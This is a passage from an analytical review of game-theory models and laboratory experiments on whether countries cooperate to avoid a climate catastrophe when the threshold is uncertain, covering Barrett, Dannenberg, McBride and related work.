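In the 2013 model the cost of each further unit rises, so the condition depends on how much each country is already cutting. If all 20 countries cut an equal share of *Q*max, the last unit costs a country *cQ*max/*N* and brings it *b* in slower warming. Full restraint is then an equilibrium only if

*X* ≥ (*Q*max − *Q*min) × (*cQ*max/*N* − *b*).

This follows from Barrett's equation for the cut that a country chooses in its own interest. For a threshold between 590 and 610, the required loss is 20 × 29.5 = 590, but a table in the journal's proof of the article gives 8,703. The table below compares the printed figures with recomputed ones, all for an average threshold of 600.

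| Possible thresholds | Loss at which the group should eliminate the risk (recomputed) | Loss at which each country would do its part (printed) | Loss at which each country would do its part (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, known | 50 | 421 | 421 |
| 590–610 | 55 | 8,703 | 590 |
| 550–650 | 78 | 9,923 | 3,150 |
| 500–700 | 150 | 11,560 | 6,800 |
| 450–750 | 263 | 13,323 | 10,950 |

The printed figures for the uncertain cases are exactly 20 times the loss required if the threshold were known to be at the top of the range. For a known threshold of 610, that loss is about 435, and 20 times the unrounded value is 8,703. Barrett also states that uncertainty multiplies the required loss by the number of countries, but his payoffs do not support this. Suppose *X* is 600, the range is 590 to 610, and the others each cut 30.5. A country that cuts one unit less saves 29 after allowing for slower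 warming, but adds a 5 percent risk of losing 600, an expected loss of 30. If it cuts only one unit, it saves 435 but loses 600. Neither is worth doing, so full restraint is an equilibrium at a loss far below 8,703. The printed figures therefore appear to be a mistake.

Two of the printed figures for the group, 113 for the range 500 to 700 and 153 for the range 450 to 750, also look too low. By Barrett's own equation for the best joint total, a group facing a loss of 113 and a range of 500 to 700 would cut only about 626 and accept some risk. It would cut the full 700 only if the loss were at least 150.

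The correction does not change the direction of the result. As the range widens from a known threshold to 450–750, the loss needed to keep each country cooperating rises 26-fold, while the loss that would justify full restraint for the group rises only about fivefold. But Barrett's claim that even a narrow range is devastating no longer holds. With a range of 590 to 610, the loss needed to keep each country cooperating is about 11 times the loss that would justify action for the group, not 158 times as he calculated. The ratio is 8.4 when the threshold is known.

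A narrower range has almost no effect on the loss needed to keep a country from dropping out. If the threshold lies between 595 and 605, a country's most tempting option is to drop out almost entirely, and a loss of 428 is enough to prevent that. The required loss grows roughly in proportion to the width of the range once the range is wider than about 15 units, half of what a country would save by dropping out.

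Rising costs also make the dividing line less sharp. In the chip game, the players contribute either everything needed or nothing. In the 2013 model, if the loss is 8,000 and the amount needed is between 450 and 750, there is an equilibrium in which each country cuts 27.7, for a total of 553, and the catastrophe is avoided about a third of the time. In another equilibrium, each country cuts 1 and the catastrophe is certain.

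### Treaties that states may leave

No authority can force a state to stay in a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if its members prefer to stay. In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose their contributions together to maximize their joint payoff, and finally each outsider chooses the contribution that is best for itself. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving, no outsider gains by joining, and the members do not want to change their obligations.

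His example, borrowed from a laboratory game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, has six countries with 40 each. If they contribute 120 in total, each keeps what it has left. If they fall short, each has a 90 percent chance of losing what it has left, so on average it keeps a tenth of that. Under a treaty with all six, each contributes 20 and keeps 20.

Suppose one country leaves. If it gives nothing and the disaster threshold is missed, it expects to keep 4, so it would pay up to 36 to prevent the disaster. The other five know this, so they give only 84 in total, or 16.80 each, leaving a gap of 36. The leaver fills the gap and keeps 4, compared with 20 if it had stayed. The five keep 23.20 each. A country that leaves contributes more instead of free riding, so none leaves.

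Barrett proves a general version of this. Whenever meeting a known threshold is an equilibrium, a treaty that includes every country is self-enforcing and sustains that equilibrium. The treaty also lets countries settle on the good equilibrium rather than the bad one, because its members choose together.

The deterrent works only if the five can commit, before the leaver moves, to giving only 84. If the leaver could commit first to giving nothing, the five would do better to pay 24 each and keep 16 than to give up and expect 4 each, and the leaver would keep all 40. Barrett justifies assuming that the five commit first by the rule of customary law that treaties bind the states that have joined them. Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues (2020), in *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions*, assume that the remaining members cannot commit first, and in their models a country may well want to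 leave if the others would still keep below the threshold without it.

Uncertainty weakens the deterrent to leaving even if the remaining members can commit. Suppose the threshold in the six-country example is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 180, so the average is still 120. Six members acting together would give 23.9 each, avoid disaster 69 percent of the time, and expect to keep 11.7 each. If one left, the other five would do best to give 24.7 each, and the leaver would give nothing and expect to keep 23. The five could no longer shift the burden to the leaver by giving less, because each unit the leaver contributed would reduce the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point. If the five gave only 84 in total, the leaver would add about 1.3, compared with 36 when the threshold was known.

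Once countries cannot coordinate on avoiding the catastrophe, a treaty can do little more than slow gradual warming. In Barrett's model such a treaty can keep only three members, however many countries there are. With *b* and *c* equal to 1, three members acting together each cut 3 units and every other country cuts 1. For 20 countries the total is 26, compared with 20 without a treaty and the 400 that would be best for gradual warming alone. Each member's payoff is 21.5. A member that left would also get 21.5, because the other two would reduce their cuts to 2 each, so no member gains by leaving. A fourth member would get 24 but could get 25.5 by leaving, because the other three would still cut 3 each.

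When the threshold is known, a treaty could in principle succeed even where coordination fails, because its members could threaten to let the catastrophe happen if anyone left. Barrett found that this threat rarely works, and that it never does in his example with 20 countries and a threshold of 600. With a threshold of 4,000, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group once the loss reaches 16,200, and countries can coordinate on it once the loss reaches 19,800.5. Between those two values, the threat can sustain a treaty only if the loss is between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5. If the loss is smaller, a country would rather leave and suffer the catastrophe. If it is larger, the other members would prefer to avoid the catastrophe without the country that left.

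### Changing the assumptions

These results assume a particular kind of uncertainty and identical countries that care only about averages and decide once. Relaxing each assumption changes the results in a different way.

Barrett acknowledges that spreading the odds evenly over a range with sharp ends favors cooperation. The last unit within such a range reduces the risk as much as any other, so countries can coordinate on the top of the range and be completely safe. A bell-shaped distribution has no such end point. Suppose its average is 600 and its standard deviation is about 5.8, the same as for even odds between 590 and 610. If the loss is 590, just enough for complete safety under even odds, the countries can sustain a total of about 605 and face a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a loss of about 6,400, because units far out in the tail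 protect only against very unlikely thresholds. Barrett found that fat tails make little difference to the outcome.

The countries in his model also know the odds. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, cites a model by Aflaki in which people share a common resource. More uncertainty about the threshold increases their consumption, but more ambiguity may reduce it. Dannenberg and colleagues found the reverse in the laboratory.

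Risk aversion makes full restraint somewhat easier to sustain, since withholding a unit from a safe group is a gamble. In the chip game, if players value money logarithmically, so that losing half of what they have is equally bad at any level of wealth, and if they count the additional €20 that each received to cover losses, the dividing line moves from 15.8 chips to about 18.6. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which is neutral without risk aversion, also becomes helpful. If the disaster costs either €5 or €25, the line moves to about 22, because the chance of a large loss worries a risk-averse player more than the chance of a small one reassures her.

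The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if people are sufficiently risk-averse and the tails of the probability distribution are sufficiently fat, the expected gain from reducing emissions can be infinite. Barrett points out that every country would then put its economy on a war footing against climate change whatever the others did, so the problem of collective restraint would disappear. He rules this out by assuming that a country's payoff rises in proportion to its wealth. Kenneth Arrow objected that unlimited disutility would imply that people place an infinite value on their own lives.

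When countries differ, each has its own dividing line, and the country least willing to contribute does not necessarily break the agreement. Suppose that one of the ten players in the chip game would lose only €5 in the disaster and the threshold lies between 145 and 155. Withholding an expensive chip costs her €0.50 on average and saves her €0.95, so she contributes only her ten cheap chips. The other nine still lose €1.50 on average for each chip they withhold. They can reach 155 by contributing about 16 of their 20 chips each, which keeps the group safe while she free-rides on their extra contributions.

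Emmerling and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They used two computer models of the world economy and climate, in which regions differ in their costs and in the harm they suffer, to test whether each region would stay in a treaty that included everyone. In the simpler model, MICA, they set a threshold at 2.5 degrees Celsius of warming, with a loss of 4 percent of economic output if it was crossed. Eight of the eleven regions were then pivotal, because the remaining members would give up on avoiding the threshold if any one of the eight left. Six of the eight had an incentive to stay. China and the Middle East did not, since cutting emissions cost them too much compared with the harm they would avoid. At a threshold of 3 degrees, every region had an incentive to leave, in many cases because the others would have cut emissions enough to avoid the threshold without it.

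In nine of the 45 combinations of threshold and damage tried with MICA, payments between regions could stabilize a treaty that included every region. Most of these combinations had thresholds between 2.25 and 2.5 degrees. In the second model, WITCH, which represents the energy system in more detail and makes rapid changes expensive, the threshold had similar effects but provided much less support for a treaty. So even when the threshold is known, the favorable result is fragile if countries differ.

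Emmerling and colleagues tested uncertainty by assuming even odds that the threshold was real or did no damage. In MICA, Africa and Latin America no longer wanted to stay, but four other regions did, including India, the United States and Europe. This was a mild test, because the regions learned the truth after deciding whether to join and before deciding how much to cut. Countries in Barrett's model have to choose their cuts without ever finding out, so the temptation they face to withhold one more unit does not arise in the same form here.

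Barrett's model treats perhaps a century of decisions as a single decision. Repeating the game does not by itself make cooperation succeed. He argues that enforcement remains weak in a repeated game if treaties have to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that after a defection the others must still prefer punishing the defector to forgiving it.

Diekert shows that time can help in another way. In his model, people share a freshwater reservoir that refills every year. If they draw too much, salt water will ruin it for good, but they do not know how much is too much. They know their present use is safe because it has not ruined the reservoir so far. If present use is valuable enough, keeping to it is an equilibrium even though the threshold is unknown. Otherwise, they increase their total use by more than would be best for the group. If the reservoir survives, they stay at the new level.

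The players in Diekert's model never raise consumption in several small steps, because crossing the threshold by a little is as bad as crossing it by a lot, and they learn from a successful step only that the new level is safe. Diekert concludes that the sharp distinction between known and unknown thresholds does not hold in a game played over time, although more uncertainty still leads to more consumption.

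Diekert's condition resembles the dividing line, with the value of all future safe use in place of *X*. But his users start from a position they know to be safe, while Barrett's countries start with almost no restraint and would have to reach safety together. Restraint is therefore easier to preserve than to create. However, Diekert's conclusion holds only if the present level of activity stays safe indefinitely and users see at once whether they have crossed the threshold. Neither is true of greenhouse gases, which accumulate, so a world with steady emissions still moves toward any threshold ahead.

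## Laboratory experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

The players in McBride's and Barrett's models work out their own average gain and act on it. Economists can test whether real people do the same by paying volunteers to play such games. They can also vary what the volunteers know about the threshold while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with governments.

### A known target and no way to talk

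For *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues ran the game from which Barrett later took his example of six countries with 40 each. Six students started with €40 each and had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. If they fell short, each had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever she had left. In each round a student could give €0, €2 or €4, and all six then saw what each player had given, but not who the players were. Half the groups missed the target, even though everyone knew it and an equal share was only €2 per round.

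The failures were expensive, since six students who give exactly €120 in total keep €120 between them, while six who give nothing keep €24 between them on average. Barrett (2011), in *Avoiding disastrous climate change is possible but not inevitable*, explained the result by a single player's incentives. A student who expects the others to give nothing should give nothing, but if she expects the other five to give €20 each, she should give €20 too, because she then keeps €20 for certain instead of €4 on average. The students were therefore in a coordination game and needed assurance that the others would give, but the rules did not let them communicate.

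They did not need much assurance, however. Suppose that a student treats the ten rounds as one decision and thinks that the others will either give €20 each or leave the fund far short of the target. If she gives €20, she keeps €20 when the others give their share and €2 on average when they don't. If she gives nothing, she keeps €4 on average either way. Giving is better if she thinks the others are more than 11 percent likely to give their share. In a version with a 50 percent chance of loss, she would have to be certain that they would, and only one group in ten reached the target.

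At a 90 percent risk, then, doubt about the others is probably only part of the explanation. The students also had to divide the €120 among themselves. If the game is treated as a single decision, any split that adds up to €120 is an equilibrium as long as nobody gives more than €36, so a student could give little and hope that others would make up the difference. Communication could help with this problem too.

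Barrett's evidence on communication came from a later experiment by Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and two colleagues, which used the 50 percent risk. When the students could not communicate, 5 of 10 groups reached the target. When they could announce after the third and seventh rounds how much they intended to give, 7 of 10 groups did. A difference of two groups could easily be due to chance, and Barrett described the differences as "not huge", though he was confident that communication would help much more at a 90 percent risk.

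Even the groups that could not communicate did better than those in the earlier experiment, where one in ten succeeded at the same risk. Barrett gives two reasons. First, Tavoni and colleagues had a computer make each player's first three contributions, at €2 each. After that, giving nothing more was worth €17 on average, while continuing at €2 was worth €20 if everyone did so. In the earlier experiment, both were worth €20. Second, the computer's contributions set a precedent. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) likewise reports better outcomes when players could communicate, although communication did not change the behaviour of the genuine free riders.

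### Four versions of the chip game

Under identical conditions, half of Milinski's groups succeeded and half failed, which made failure look largely random. Barrett and Dannenberg disputed this, expecting that groups able to communicate would nearly always succeed if they knew the threshold and nearly always fail if they did not.

They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to play the chip game already described, in which each of ten players holds ten cheap chips and ten expensive ones. Before contributing, each player typed in a nonbinding proposal for the group's total and a nonbinding pledge for her own contribution. All ten players saw these numbers and then chose their contributions at the same time. The players knew one another only by letters from A to J, and the instructions did not mention climate change. Before the game, the students answered questions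 that tested whether they understood the rules, and they played five practice rounds, each with a different group.

Barrett and Dannenberg assigned the students at random to four versions, with ten groups in each. In the first, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In another, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, and in the remaining version both were uncertain. All values in a range were equally likely. A volunteer settled the uncertain numbers at the end by spinning a wheel on a computer screen, and the students had 15 minutes beforehand to get used to it.

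| What the players did not know | Mean total (chips) | Lowest and highest total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 152 and 161 | 10 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 1 group cut the risk to 93%; 9 faced certain disaster |
| Threshold and size of the loss | 79.9 | 44 and 120 | 3 groups cut the risk to 91%, 86% and 80%; 7 faced certain disaster |

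The four groups that had reduced their risk all lost on the spin of the wheel, so every group that did not know the threshold suffered the disaster. Of the 20 groups that knew it, 18 escaped. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than she had pledged, even though the other nine supported the effort.

Not knowing the size of the loss did no visible harm, as the theory implies. All ten of those groups succeeded, compared with eight when the loss was known, and none gave fewer than 152 chips. The difference in successes is well within what chance could produce, and Barrett and Dannenberg found no significant difference in contributions either.

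When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average group did not reach 100. Thirty percent of the players gave nothing and 36 percent gave exactly ten chips. A quarter also gave some of their expensive chips, but in nine of the ten groups those chips did not reduce the risk.

Some earlier experimenters had blamed misjudgment for the failure of restraint. In their games, players claimed money from a common pool of unknown size and got nothing if their total claims exceeded it. The more uncertain the size, the more the players tended to overestimate it and the more they claimed. Misjudgment does not seem to explain the results of the chip game. Before the wheel was spun, Barrett and Dannenberg asked the students for their best guess of the threshold, and the guesses averaged 151 in one version and 153 in the other, close to the true average of 150. Attitudes to risk do not explain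 the results either. About 60 percent of the students preferred a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing, and these students contributed neither more nor less than the rest.

### On either side of the dividing line

In theory, full restraint stops being an equilibrium at a range of 15.8 chips, far narrower than the 100 chips in the first experiment. To test this more precisely, Barrett and Dannenberg ran the game with ranges of 10, 20 and 30 chips, all centered on 150. They compared 500 students, but 200 of these were the players from the first experiment who had faced a known threshold of 150 or a range of 100 to 200, so the two studies are not independent tests of those two conditions.

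Giving an expensive chip costs a player €0.95 net, and the table shows how much it increases her safety in each version. The theory predicts full restraint in the first two rows if the players coordinate, and no contributions in the other three.

| Possible thresholds | Safety bought by one expensive chip | Total needed to be safe | Mean total | Lowest and highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15.00 | 150 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 |
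| 145–155 | €1.50 | 155 | 153.5 | 148 and 160 |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 160 | 117.4 | 80 and 139 |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 165 | 112.9 | 68 and 130 |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 200 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 lowered the average total by 36 chips, and widening it from 20 to 30 lowered it by fewer than 5 more. No group reduced its risk in the 140–160 or 135–165 version, though one group in the 140–160 version stopped at 139. Each of the two versions inside the dividing line differed highly significantly from each of the three outside it.

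Two other possible explanations for the drop don't work well. The first is that a wider range requires more chips for complete safety, because the ranges share the same average. That may matter at 100–200, where every player must give every chip she has and nobody can make up for a defector. But a group needs only five more chips to be safe at 140–160 than at 145–155, about €0.50 per player. The second is that the players might have found it harder to agree on how to divide the burden. But the division was easier at 140–160, where 16 chips each is exactly enough, than at 145–155, where some players must give 15 chips and others 16 to reach 155, and the groups at 145–155 still cooperated.

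Barrett and Dannenberg tested no range between 10 and 20 chips wide, so their results do not show exactly how wide the range must be for cooperation to collapse. The results fit the 18.6 chips calculated earlier for risk-averse players as well as they fit 15.8.

A small amount of uncertainty was not harmless either. Only four of the ten groups in the 145–155 version made themselves completely safe, and the other six had between a 30 and an 80 percent chance of escaping. The reported totals imply that a group in this version had, on average, roughly a 65 to 80 percent chance of escaping, whereas eight of ten groups escaped when the threshold was known. The difference in outcomes is not statistically significant, but ten groups per version are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

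### What the pledges were worth

The gap between what players promised and what they gave also widened with uncertainty. The last two columns, taken from a questionnaire, show the share of players whose main reason for their pledge was to signal their intentions or create trust, and the share who trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges.

| Possible thresholds | Mean pledge | Mean contribution | Gave at least what they pledged | Pledged to signal or build trust | Trusted others' pledges |
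|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 71% | 47% |
| 145–155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 72% | 47% |
| 140–160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | 50% | 27% |
| 135–165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | 29% | 29% |
| 100–200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 24% | 10% |

The average pledge barely changed between versions. It was highest in the version where players gave least and 82 percent of them broke their pledges. No one could have predicted from the pledges alone which groups would fail.

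Economists call promises that cost nothing to make or break "cheap talk." When the threshold is known, a player who believes the others' pledges wants to keep her own, as in any coordination game. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, she does better by giving nothing, even if she believes every pledge. Making a pledge can still help her, because it may persuade others to give. Two thirds of the players who faced the uncertain threshold said they pledged mainly to get others to contribute, compared with 17 percent of those who knew the threshold.

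When players knew the threshold, 83 percent proposed a total of exactly 150 chips, and most said they wanted the best result for the group. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, the best total for the group was 200, but only 29 percent proposed that. Players most often said they wanted to suggest a realistic target or to stimulate others' contributions, and they thought a figure below 200 would be more credible. The average proposal was 166, which would have left a 34 percent risk of disaster. The average group then pledged 158 and gave 77, which made disaster certain.

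Players who knew the threshold also used pledges to find and fill shortfalls. If the pledges added up to less than 150, players tended to give more than they had promised, and a third of them said their main concern was safety or making up for contributions that might be missing. In the 145–155 version, a low total led some players to give more than they had pledged and others to give less, which Barrett and Dannenberg interpret as a loss of trust. With wider ranges, the total pledged made no clear difference to whether players kept their word.

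Players felt most betrayed just beyond the dividing line. About 30 percent of those in the 140–160 and 135–165 versions felt "very much" betrayed by others, compared with 10 percent when the threshold was known and 16 percent when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that players in the 100–200 version had not expected a better outcome.

The students answered these questions after seeing what everyone gave, so some of their answers may be justifications of what they had done. When asked whether they generally kept their word, 56 percent of those who had known the threshold said "always", compared with 36 percent of those who had faced the widest range, although Barrett and Dannenberg had assigned them at random. The figures on pledges and contributions do not depend on what the students said about their motives.

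Publicity does not appear to close the gap between what players pledge and what they give. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021) describes a later chip game with a "name-and-shame" design. Players pledged more, but most still gave fewer chips than they had promised, and they gave barely more than they would have without the design.

### Contributions above zero

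The theory underestimated how much people give once cooperation breaks down. It predicts that nobody contributes any chips beyond the dividing line, but the average group gave between 77 and 117 chips. This is partly because the chips were cheap. A player who gives all ten pays €1 and gets €0.50 back, while the other nine players gain €4.50 between them. A third of the players in the 100–200 version said they contributed because the chips were cheap, or as a compromise between their own interest and the group's. People in other laboratory prisoners' dilemmas also tend to give something between nothing and the amount that would be best for the group.

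But a group that gives all its cheap chips reaches only 100, and the averages in the 140–160 and 135–165 versions were higher. Many players were giving expensive chips in groups that were going to fail anyway. At 140–160, a third of the players gave 16 chips, the full share and the most common contribution. In a group with the average total of 117, such a player lost about €5.10, not counting the €20 each student received to cover losses, while a player who gave nothing gained about €1.90. If everyone had given 16, each would have gained €12.

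Contributions dropped steeply at the line and kept falling as the range widened further. The theory does not predict this further decline, because it puts contributions at zero everywhere beyond the line. Players gave significantly less at 100–200 than at 140–160 or 135–165. The share who gave either nothing or exactly their ten cheap chips rose from 38 percent at 140–160 to 44 percent at 135–165 and 66 percent at 100–200.

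A disaster with an unknown threshold still motivates people somewhat. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, added a version with no threshold and no €15 loss, in which chips brought only their small direct benefit. Groups in this version gave 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold was anywhere from 100 to 200 and 151 when it was known. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that warnings of dangerous climate change have probably led countries to cut emissions a little more than they otherwise would have.

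But the extra 28 chips may simply reflect the larger stakes. Full cooperation is worth €4 more per player than no cooperation when there is no threshold, and €14 more when the threshold is uncertain. Earlier experiments had shown that people give more when cooperation is worth more to the group.

### Students playing once for a few euros

Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the versions at random and changed only what the players knew, so uncertainty about the threshold very likely caused cooperation to collapse in their laboratory. Whether it would do the same among governments depends on how closely the game resembles their situation.

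All the players were students at one university, which is normal in this field. This matters less for comparing versions of the game than for estimating the exact amounts players give. Professional negotiators might be better at spotting or making empty pledges.

The small sums are less of a problem than they look, because multiplying every amount by a billion would not move the model's dividing line, which depends only on the ratio of the loss to the net cost of a chip. But if each player had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, with the same chips, the line would have been at about 105 chips, and full restraint would have been an equilibrium even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. The collapse in that version therefore depends on the ratio of loss to cost used in the experiment. The players' generosity is also hard to extrapolate, since people who give away ten chips at €0.10 each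 may be less willing to make a real sacrifice.

Every player had the same chips and faced the same loss, so a fair share was obvious. When the threshold was known to be 150, at least half of the players gave exactly 15. Countries, however, differ in wealth, costs and what they would lose, and later experiments with unequal players test how much these differences matter. The wheel also gave the players exact odds, which scientists cannot give to negotiators.

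The players made their real decisions only once, among strangers. The groups changed in each practice round, so players could learn the rules but not build a reputation. Governments deal with one another for decades and can respond to a broken promise by reducing their own efforts. It is unclear whether repeated dealings would help, because in repeated laboratory games without a threshold, cooperation usually starts fairly high and then declines steadily.

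Finally, no player could fine or exclude someone who gave too little. This hardly mattered when the threshold was known, because the disaster punished defection, but nothing punished it when the threshold was unknown. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that agreeing on a collective target is less important for negotiators than agreeing on a way to enforce contributions, but they did not include enforcement in any version of their game.

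## Experiments that limit or qualify the finding

### Five players who can only join or stay out

The chip game measures how much people give. McBride's laboratory test comes closer to the question of how many will take part, because his players could only join or stay out. He ran 14 sessions, each with 25 or 30 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each of about 30 paid rounds, a computer sorted the students into new groups of five and gave each student one token to keep or spend. If enough members of a group spent their tokens, everyone in the group won a prize. The prize was worth 3 tokens in one session and 6 in the other 13, so the cost-to-stake ratio was one third or one sixth. The students could not communicate.

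McBride used the same three sets of possible thresholds as in his theory. With the widest range, each joiner raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 tokens if the prize is 3 and 1.2 tokens if it is 6. Joining costs 1 token, so nobody should join for the small prize and everybody should join for the large one. The table compares these predictions with the average number of joiners from the eighth round on, when the students had some experience.

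| | Threshold known to be 3 | 2, 3 or 4, equally likely | 1 to 5, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 3: predicted | 3 | not tested | 0 |
| Prize of 3: observed | 2.67 | not tested | 2.30 |
| Prize of 6: predicted | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Prize of 6: observed | 3.43 | 3.45 | 3.56 |

Both averages moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly. The evidence for the small prize comes from a single session with 25 students, and a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because it treats every decision as independent although the same students decided repeatedly. For the large prize, the average number of joiners under the widest range varied from 2.88 in one session to 3.96 in another. In four sessions with the large prize, McBride switched between a known threshold and the widest range partway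 through, and students joined more often under uncertainty in only one of those four.

The extra joiners under uncertainty also did not make groups more successful. With the widest range, an average of 3.56 joiners implies a 71 percent chance of success, because each joiner adds 20 percentage points. With a known threshold of 3, a group succeeds about 82 percent of the time if students join independently at the average rate for that threshold. So even with the large prize, uncertainty probably left the groups slightly worse off, because they could not arrange for all five members to join.

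Before each decision, the students stated how likely it was that none, one, two, three or four of the others would join, and they earned more if they were accurate. McBride used these answers to calculate each student's chance of being pivotal. Only 65 percent of decisions followed the rule of joining when that chance is at least *c/v*. With the small prize and the widest range, everyone should stay out under the rule, but half of the decisions were to join. Still, students joined about three quarters of the time when their chance of being pivotal was far above *c/v*, compared with a little less than half the time when it was far below.

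This gradual response helps explain why uncertainty often failed to raise participation even with the large prize. When the threshold was known to be 3, many students thought it quite likely that exactly two others would join, which gave them a high chance of being pivotal. With the widest range of thresholds, the chance of being pivotal is fixed at 20 percent. A strict maximizer would join in both cases, since 20 percent exceeds one sixth, but a student who responds to the size of the chance joins less often at 20 percent.

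The students also worried more about joining a lost cause than about joining needlessly, which may reflect risk aversion or concern for the group's success. In preliminary work, McBride correctly predicted about 90 percent of decisions after accounting for risk aversion and a preference for cooperation. He concludes that uncertainty about the threshold may help when the benefits are large and the uncertainty is small, but will almost certainly hurt when the benefits are small.

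### Why the ten-player games collapsed further

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found disappears when the two games are put on the same scale. The scale is the value of the safety gained from one more unit of restraint, divided by what that unit costs the person who gives it. Theory predicts that restraint can hold when this ratio is at least 1. In McBride's game with the widest range, the ratio is 1.2 for the large prize and 0.6 for the small one. In the chip game, it is about 1.6 for thresholds of 145–155, 0.8 for 140–160, 0.5 for 135–165 and 0.16 for 100–200. Restraint held in McBride's game with the large prize and in the chip game at 145–155, so these two results agree.

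The remaining conflict is between McBride's small prize, where participation fell by 14 percent, and the chip game at 135–165, where contributions fell by 25 percent. No version of McBride's game offered as little as the 0.16 at which contributions in the chip game fell by half.

Several features of the designs could account for the rest. Chip players who didn't trust the others could contribute just their ten cheap chips, and many did. McBride's students had no cheap option. They could show goodwill only by joining, which cost everyone the same and counted in full.

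When the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, the chip players also gained no safety until their group had given the equivalent of all its cheap chips. By contrast, in McBride's widest range, a student who joined had a one-in-five chance of success even if all the others stayed out.

The stake needed to sustain participation grows with the number of possible thresholds, and a group of five can face at most five. So continued participation in a group of five is weak evidence that people would keep participating in a large group whose possible thresholds span the same proportion of its size.

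Finally, uncertainty had less cooperation to reduce in McBride's groups than among the chip players. With the small prize and a known threshold of 3, McBride's groups averaged only 2.67 joiners, and if the students joined independently, groups reached the threshold a little over half the time. The chip players could exchange pledges, and eight of ten groups reached the threshold when it was known.

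### Unknown odds

McBride's students and the chip players all knew the odds of each possible threshold, but Dannenberg and colleagues did not tell some of their players the odds. They used Milinski's ten-round game for six players, but groups that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of their remaining money for certain, instead of facing a 90 percent chance of losing it all. Before the first and sixth rounds, each student could propose a nonbinding total for the group.

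The published article compares three versions of the game. An earlier working paper, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), covers five, with ten groups in each. In one version the threshold was €120. In the others it could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, and a volunteer drew a ball from a bag at the end to determine it. Some groups knew that every value was equally likely, and others knew that €120 was the most likely and that values further from it were less likely.

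The ambiguous versions required odds that nobody in the room knew, including the experimenters. In one, a student went to another room and distributed about 50 balls among the possible values however she liked, without knowing what they were for. In the other, the bag held a set of balls with a peaked distribution, to which 12 students had each added one ball of a color they chose. The table shows how much the groups gave and how many would have succeeded at two possible thresholds.

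| What the students knew | Mean total | Lowest and highest total | Enough for €80 | Enough for €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is €120 | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Odds, peaked at €120 | €99 | €78 and €140 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Odds, all values equally likely | €101 | €58 and €122 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Peaked odds, altered by 12 unknown balls | €84 | €36 and €120 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
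| Nothing about the odds | €83 | €26 and €118 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last column makes the loss from uncertainty look larger than it was, because €120 is no longer the right target when all values are equally likely. Groups in that version gave €101 on average, almost exactly the €100 that was best for them and far above the €40 or less predicted for selfish players. They had about a 43 percent chance of escaping. By contrast, chip players facing the 100–200 range gave well under half of their best total.

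One reason may be that the thresholds came in steps of €20 and the students paid in rounds. The working paper gives an example in which six students have each given €18 by the last round, for a total of €108. If all six give €2 more, each can expect €11.7. If one student keeps her €2, the group has €118, which would meet a threshold of €100 but not one of €120, and she expects €11.3. A small payment can therefore bring the group up to the next possible threshold, which gives each student a selfish reason to contribute once the group is close.

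Groups with unknown odds gave about €17 less on average than groups with known odds. This drop is less certain than the one from not knowing the threshold. In comparisons between pairs of versions, no difference between known and unknown odds was significant at the 5 percent level, and with ten groups per version, chance could account for some of the gap. But in a statistical model that adjusted for the students' proposals and stated motives, both versions with unknown odds did worse than the version with peaked odds.

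First proposals averaged between €120 and €127 in every version, so the students who did not know the odds were not aiming lower at the start. But the groups with unknown odds gave about €10 in the first round, compared with almost €12 in the other versions, and the slow start tended to last. One group that knew nothing about the odds gave €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while another gave €14 in the first round and €118 in total. When the threshold was known, groups that started slowly caught up because they could see exactly how much more they needed.

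Dannenberg and colleagues infer that people who lack a precise target look to one another for guidance. In the questionnaire, 31 percent of all the students said they had given less than planned because others gave little, while only 6 percent said they had given more because others gave a lot. Where the odds were even or unknown, groups that shared the burden unequally also gave much less in total. Caution may have added to the effect, because a student who assumes the worst about unknown odds expects a threshold of €240. The group could meet that threshold only by giving up everything, so she has no reason to give.

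The published article concludes that early and credible commitment helps groups cope with uncertainty. That is plausible, but the experimenters did not control which groups gave more at the start. A group with several generous members would give more in the first round and in later ones, even if its early giving influenced nobody.

### Unequal wealth and a stated target

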